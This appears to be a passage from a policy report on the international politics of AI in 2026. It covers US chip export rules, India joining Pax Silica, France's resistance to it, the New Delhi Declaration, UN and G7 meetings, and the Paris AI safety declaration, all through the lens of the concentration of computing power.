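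The more serious objection is that Washington can withdraw access. *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI* took the promise of ownership seriously but expected the United States to keep its leverage over upgrades, replacement parts and the most advanced models. It asked what would happen if a sanctions dispute or diplomatic crisis arose after deployment. Four months later, Washington made Anthropic switch off its two best models for foreigners, who would have lost access even if they had owned the data centre.

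A second example came in November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded Biden's diffusion rule, which Kratsios had criticised in New Delhi for placing countries like India in a second tier. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting requirements. An American hyperscaler that meets them can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without the new licence, while a Singaporean competitor would need one.

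The American government's reason for this is that it considers the five countries unusually likely to let chips reach China. It also has a strong interest in being a reliable supplier, since every interruption encourages foreign customers to look elsewhere. Fable 5 was back within three weeks. These are good reasons to think Washington will not impose a years-long cutoff on an ally, but they are less reassuring about a cutoff of a few weeks in a crisis, or about rules that make chips reach a local company more slowly than its American competitor.

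*What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI* counts about 130 sovereign AI projects backed by governments outside the United States and China in early 2026, up from about 50 in 2024. Many aim to reduce dependence on foreign technology, including American technology. In conversations at the summit, people worried less about the details of the export program than about whether the United States was a predictable partner.

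### India signs with Washington

On 20 February, the day Kratsios spoke, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. It covers everything from mining and processing minerals to designing chips and building data centres. Its members want to avoid relying on any single source, above all China. The State Department had launched it in December 2025 without India. The Carnegie Endowment noted that people had worried that India would miss its chance to shape chip supply chains, and that few had expected it to sign so soon after being invited in January.

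India and the United States also signed a joint statement, the India-US AI Opportunity Partnership, which Sharjah 24's *India joins Pax Silica, signs AI partnership with US* (2026) describes as a bilateral addendum to the Pax Silica declaration. ISAS (2026), a South Asia research institute in Singapore, expected the two agreements to tie India more closely to American supply chains and computing capacity, and saw them as a renewal of relations after a year of tariff disputes. In Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026), Sergio Gor, the American ambassador, said the Pax Silica coalition would "define the 21st century economic and technological order".

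Much of this has yet to happen. In June Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, told IANS that India had "the potential to be a comprehensive partner", according to ProKerala's *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch* (2026). He named chip manufacturing and critical mineral processing as areas for closer work. Business Standard's *The import factor* (2026) argued that the pact gave India a new dilemma. India gets most of its rare-earth magnets from China, which could respond to closer ties with Washington long before any American-backed supplier is ready.

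### France's resistance and the common path

Two days before India signed up to Pax Silica, Macron told students in New Delhi that India, France and Europe did not want to depend wholly on the United States or China. France resisted the initiative that spring. On 27 March EU governments failed to authorise talks on joining, and Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* reported that France would have voted against. France told Agence Europe that seven other countries shared its position and also wanted clarification. Bertuzzi (2026), in *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*, wrote that France regarded the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour, and Greece, Finland and Sweden had already joined on their own.

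The European Commission gave France some of the assurances it wanted. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*, the Pax Silica declaration is not legally binding and leaves the EU free to set its own rules. The Commission also wanted Washington to confirm that Europe could buy advanced chips without export restrictions. On 25 June, while the American order against Anthropic's models was still in force, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the EU had joined.

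According to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, supporters of the decision thought Europe could shape the rules from inside, while critics thought it was locking itself into an American-designed system. The supporters have the better case on the declaration itself, because it is not binding. The EU's promise in a separate trade agreement to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips is likely to affect its dependence on American technology more.

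By the summer, France was part of Pax Silica through the EU, and India had been a member for four months. India's signature is consistent with what Macron said about independence, since he had also accepted cooperation with American companies. It also fits India's practice of buying weapons from several suppliers at once. India can get chips from the United States and fighter jets from France, and it has no obvious reason to choose between them.

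This weakens the idea of France and India as a third force. The European Union has ASML, a supplier the United States needs, and France has an AI developer whose models it hopes will replace some American ones. India has less bargaining power in chips and more to gain from early access to them. The two countries can share research and start-ups, but Macron cannot count on India's support when France objects to an American plan.

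In November the United States asked its Pax Silica partners to sign the San Francisco Declaration, which calls for a joint list of AI technologies and supply chains that need more protection. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) names ten signatories, including India and Singapore. Washington published its licence requirement for chips going to Singapore the same week. Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow, but France was on neither list.

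## What multilateral cooperation has delivered

In New Delhi, Macron promised to shape the rules of AI with allies who shared his belief in "global balance" and "efficient multilateralism". He defined neither phrase, but the rest of the speech suggests that balance meant room for more than two powers. Efficient multilateralism seems to have meant that allies would write rules together and poorer countries would get access to the technology. Il Sole 24 Ore linked the phrase to cooperation "based on mutual respect", and Digital Watch reported that he said the summit's real name was "AI together".

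Governments met about AI many times in 2026, at the UN, in the G7 and in several newer groups. They made some progress on protecting children and on testing the most capable models, but agreed on almost nothing about the concentration of computing power.

### The New Delhi Declaration

India wanted a text that nearly every government could sign. According to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), 88 countries and organisations had endorsed the declaration by 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days, bringing the total to 91. Two of the 91 are organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency), so 89 countries endorsed it, compared with 58 for the Paris statement.

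*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) lists China and all the G7 countries as endorsers, including the United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign in Paris. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the text, as did Israel and Iran. Africa is less well represented, with 12 of its 54 countries on the list. Nigeria and South Africa are missing, as is the African Union Commission, which had signed in Paris.

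In the declaration, the governments "recognize the importance" of making AI resources cheaper and easier to get, and they "take note" of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for promoting access. In diplomatic language, taking note of a document means acknowledging that it exists without approving it. The declaration gives no one a right to GPU time. The governments take note of something six times, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. The words "concentration", "monopoly" and "competition" do not appear, although avoiding market concentration had been one of the priorities in Paris.

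A draft of 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final text and has all the same references to voluntary measures, so the leaders did not weaken the text at the summit. The draft was already a revised version, so any hard bargaining had taken place before then. Fortune (2026) reported that many people had hoped the summit would help middle powers keep the benefits of AI from going mainly to a handful of American and Chinese companies, but it produced a text that both Washington and Beijing could endorse without changing anything.

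Brookings thought the American signature might show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even though Kratsios had just rejected global governance of AI. That is possible, but Washington gave up very little by signing.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN has gone furthest in describing how concentrated computing power is. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and two co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel put the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). These shares are higher than Epoch AI's 72% and 10%, partly because the panel counted only the largest installations.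 According to eTrade for all, Guterres named the concentration of AI power as one of the report's main lessons.

The co-chairs recommended no policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. That makes it harder for a government to dismiss the figures as propaganda, but it leaves diplomats to decide what to do about them.

Diplomats met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN invited all 193 member states, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption and economic growth. In a United Nations transcript, one speaker argued that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence", because those with the most compute have more influence over which risks researchers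 measure and in which languages they test models. For example, testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili requires paying for chips, and a company with few Swahili-speaking customers may not do it. The same speaker said that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance.

The Dialogue produced no negotiated agreement, but its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, summarized the points on which they saw views converging. According to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, one was that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop and govern AI. The co-chairs called for sustained investment but named no sum and no donor. In January 2026, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on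 AI Governance 2026* had proposed a more definite framework for sharing compute through regional hubs, with a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits to pay for it.

Guterres had asked in New Delhi for a fund of $3 billion. If all of it went on data centres, at Jensen Huang's figure of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, it would buy 50 to 60 megawatts of capacity, about what Mistral alone expected to have by the summer. The fund is also meant to pay for skills and data. Tanner and colleagues describe the Geneva meeting at length and mention no pledge to the fund. South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) for financing and measurable progress to back up the commitments governments had already made.

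The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Dialogue. Governments were the only group to put building national capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This helps to explain why UN texts discuss concentration mainly as a lack of access. A finance minister in a poor country can do more with a thousand GPUs than with a resolution criticising Google for having millions of them. But access and concentration are separate problems. A fund that tripled Kenya's computing capacity would barely change the American share of the world's total.

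Large companies are closely involved in this work. The new UN-backed AI for Good Global Commission first met on 8 July and aims to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Its roughly 44 members include the presidents of several smaller countries and the heads of Nvidia and Amazon. There is a good case for including the companies because they have the equipment that poorer countries need, but the commission is unlikely to recommend that they own less of it.

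### Evian

Macron had more control over the G7, whose leaders he hosted in Evian from 15 to 17 June. They adopted nine statements, on subjects including cancer, migrant smuggling and critical minerals. *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (Macron, 2026) lists all nine, and none is on AI alone.

The leaders discussed AI on the last day with about a dozen heads of technology companies. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that France had invited a leading AI company from each G7 country and one from India. Bitter took the guest list as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on the United States, which had cut off Anthropic's best models five days earlier. Modi told the session that the true measure of AI was not how powerful the machines become (Embassy of India in Kathmandu, *English Translation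 of Prime Minister's statement during the G7 Summit*, 2026).

The G7 leaders included their AI commitments in texts about other subjects. They promised to share data and to develop impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. They also asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). These commitments are not binding and do not address who owns the computing capacity.

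Child protection did much better. In New Delhi, Macron had named it as an aim of his G7 presidency, and one of the nine statements was a call for a safer digital space for minors. The University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, which tracks the G7's promises, counted 14 commitments in it. The leaders want companies to design services with safety in mind, adapt chatbots to the user's age and help stop AI-generated images of child abuse. All five guest countries (Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea) supported the call.

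Every G7 government can protect children under its own laws without losing power to another, and the Trump administration also wants such laws. Reducing the concentration of compute, however, would require the United States to give up an advantage over the other six members, and the G7 adopts its texts by consensus.

At his closing press conference, Macron announced plans for a "platform for discussion and cooperation" among democracies, which would set common standards for frontier models and share information about cyber risks. The plan was narrower than what he had discussed in New Delhi. It may well be efficient, since a group of democracies can agree faster and on more. It is less obviously balanced because it excludes China, as the G7 does, and Bitter thought this cast doubt on the group's claim to speak for the whole world.

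The follow-up was modest. The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss AI security and the protection of minors. According to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), they issued a chair's statement on AI security that mentioned a high-level expert group as one option. A chair's statement carries less weight than a declaration every minister has adopted.

### Two meetings in Paris

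France got firmer promises by asking fewer governments. On 9 November, nine heads of state and government signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris, along with the heads of nine companies. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). India, the United States, Germany and Italy did not sign. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta or Amazon.

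The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have a way of shutting down any model under their control, including during training. The governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also plan a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public collection of test results. These commitments are more specific than anything in the New Delhi text, but they are voluntary, and the document sets no penalties for companies that break them. The French presidency's version has a more modest title, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026).

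The declaration doesn't address concentration, and one passage could make it slightly worse. The developers acknowledge the risk that users will strip the safeguards out of a model, which is easiest when the weights are public. They want to address this while "preserving the benefits of open-weight development". But if governments eventually restrict open-weight models to prevent tampering, they will weaken one of the few checks on what the leading developers can charge.

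The G7 finally held a meeting devoted to concentration on 4 December, when the French competition authority and the economy ministry's competition directorate hosted their counterparts in Paris. Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the subject as the inputs that AI developers need. The digital ministers had already welcomed such work in May, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. The leaders' AI texts give no one enforcement powers. The group of competition authorities can't give companies orders either, but each authority can enforce its own country's law.

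### Nairobi, BRICS and Shanghai

Access for poorer countries also came up at the Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi, which Macron co-chaired with President William Ruto of Kenya, but Macron's later account of the summit concerned investment in general. Participants wanted guarantees that cover an investor's first losses, because private lenders avoid the many African countries with poor credit ratings or none. In Evian, G7 leaders and their guests supported extending an existing African insurance scheme of this kind to the whole continent. The scheme is not an AI policy, though it might one day help to finance a data centre in Mombasa.

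At a summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the year before India's presidency of the group, BRICS leaders called for the UN to lead global AI governance. As a BRICS member, India has therefore supported a leading role for the UN, while also joining Washington's Pax Silica.

China has gone further by founding an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, probably with its headquarters in that city. Experts at a Brookings discussion that month noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and described the launch as mostly for show. They thought China had done more for other countries by releasing open-weight models than by diplomacy. That is probably right, since ministries can already download Chinese models, whereas the organisation has not yet provided anything.

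Macron considers a Chinese-led organisation alongside an American-led supply-chain pact nearly the opposite of global balance. Some of the experts feared the two would push countries to see AI governance as a choice between Washington and Beijing.

### What voluntary texts are worth

Critics of the New Delhi Declaration say that India won broad support by leaving out anything enforceable. The comparison with Paris supports them, since the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, which mentioned market concentration, but signed the New Delhi text, which didn't. Two cases are weak evidence, particularly because the Trump administration also disliked the Paris language on inclusion and sustainability. But the November declaration fits the same pattern, as it made firmer promises and only nine governments signed it.

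Defenders reply that non-binding texts often turn into law, and they have some good examples. At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading developers promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks. California's SB 53 has required large developers to do so since January 2026. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system in nearly the same words as a non-binding recommendation by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A voluntary text gives legislators wording that companies have already accepted and lets them see what compliance costs before they make it compulsory.

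Legislators can only build on an idea that is in the text. California could build on Seoul because the companies had promised something specific, but the New Delhi Declaration contains nothing on concentration for a legislator to copy. Voluntary commitments can also fade. Concentration was in the Paris text but not in the New Delhi Declaration a year later. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, in which companies report on how they manage risks, nearly disappeared too. The G7's digital ministers praised its revised reporting framework in their May declaration, but the leaders did not mention it in Evian three weeks later. It reappeared in the November declaration.

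The reply is therefore persuasive on safety, but so far much less so on concentration, with access somewhere in between. The New Delhi charter gives poorer countries a text to cite when they ask for money, but it would not be of much use to them without a donor, a sum and a date.

### Who could limit a hold on compute

| Forum | Power to bind | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN Security Council | Can bind every member state | The United States and China each have a veto |
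| UN Dialogue and panel | None | They can only inform and persuade |
| G7 leaders | None, unless members change their own laws | The United States has to agree |
| Competition authorities | Can block mergers and fine companies | Being large is not illegal |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not yet known | The United States is outside it |
| EU supercomputer programme | Can buy and share machines | Small budgets and American chips |

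No international forum could make the United States give up part of its compute. The Security Council, which met to discuss AI on 23 September, can legally impose limits on states, but the United States would veto any that applied to itself. So far, only the United States has restricted another country's access to chips on a large scale, through export controls.

Companies are easier to reach, because the European Commission or an American court can stop a hyperscaler from buying a rival or forcing cloud customers to use its own AI models. But these powers apply to mergers and abuses, and a company that grows by ordering more chips breaks no European or American law. The Commission also rarely considers a company dominant if it has less than 40% of a market, and even Google owns only about a quarter of the world's AI compute. The authorities that met in Paris could do most by acting together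 on exclusive supply contracts and takeovers disguised as hiring deals before one company's share gets much larger.

The other approach is to add computing capacity elsewhere, as Europe is doing with the Alice Recoque supercomputer. It comes from an EU programme that has its own budget and the legal power to buy machines. The supercomputer costs very little by hyperscalers' standards, but researchers in France, the Netherlands and Greece will be able to apply for time on it. None of the 2026 declarations provides computing time that researchers can apply for.

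### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in the series in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028. Switzerland endorsed both the Paris and the New Delhi texts. It is not in the EU or the G7, so it may find it easier than France did to bring in both the United States and China. The UN will hold its second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, and by then the scientific panel should have published a short study of which governance measures work. The UN does not yet have a mandate for a third Dialogue.

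Several people and governments that pushed for cooperation in 2026 will have less influence by then. Guterres, who proposed the $3 billion fund, leaves office on 31 December 2026. France's G7 presidency ends the same day and passes to the United States. Macron's term as president ends in May 2027.
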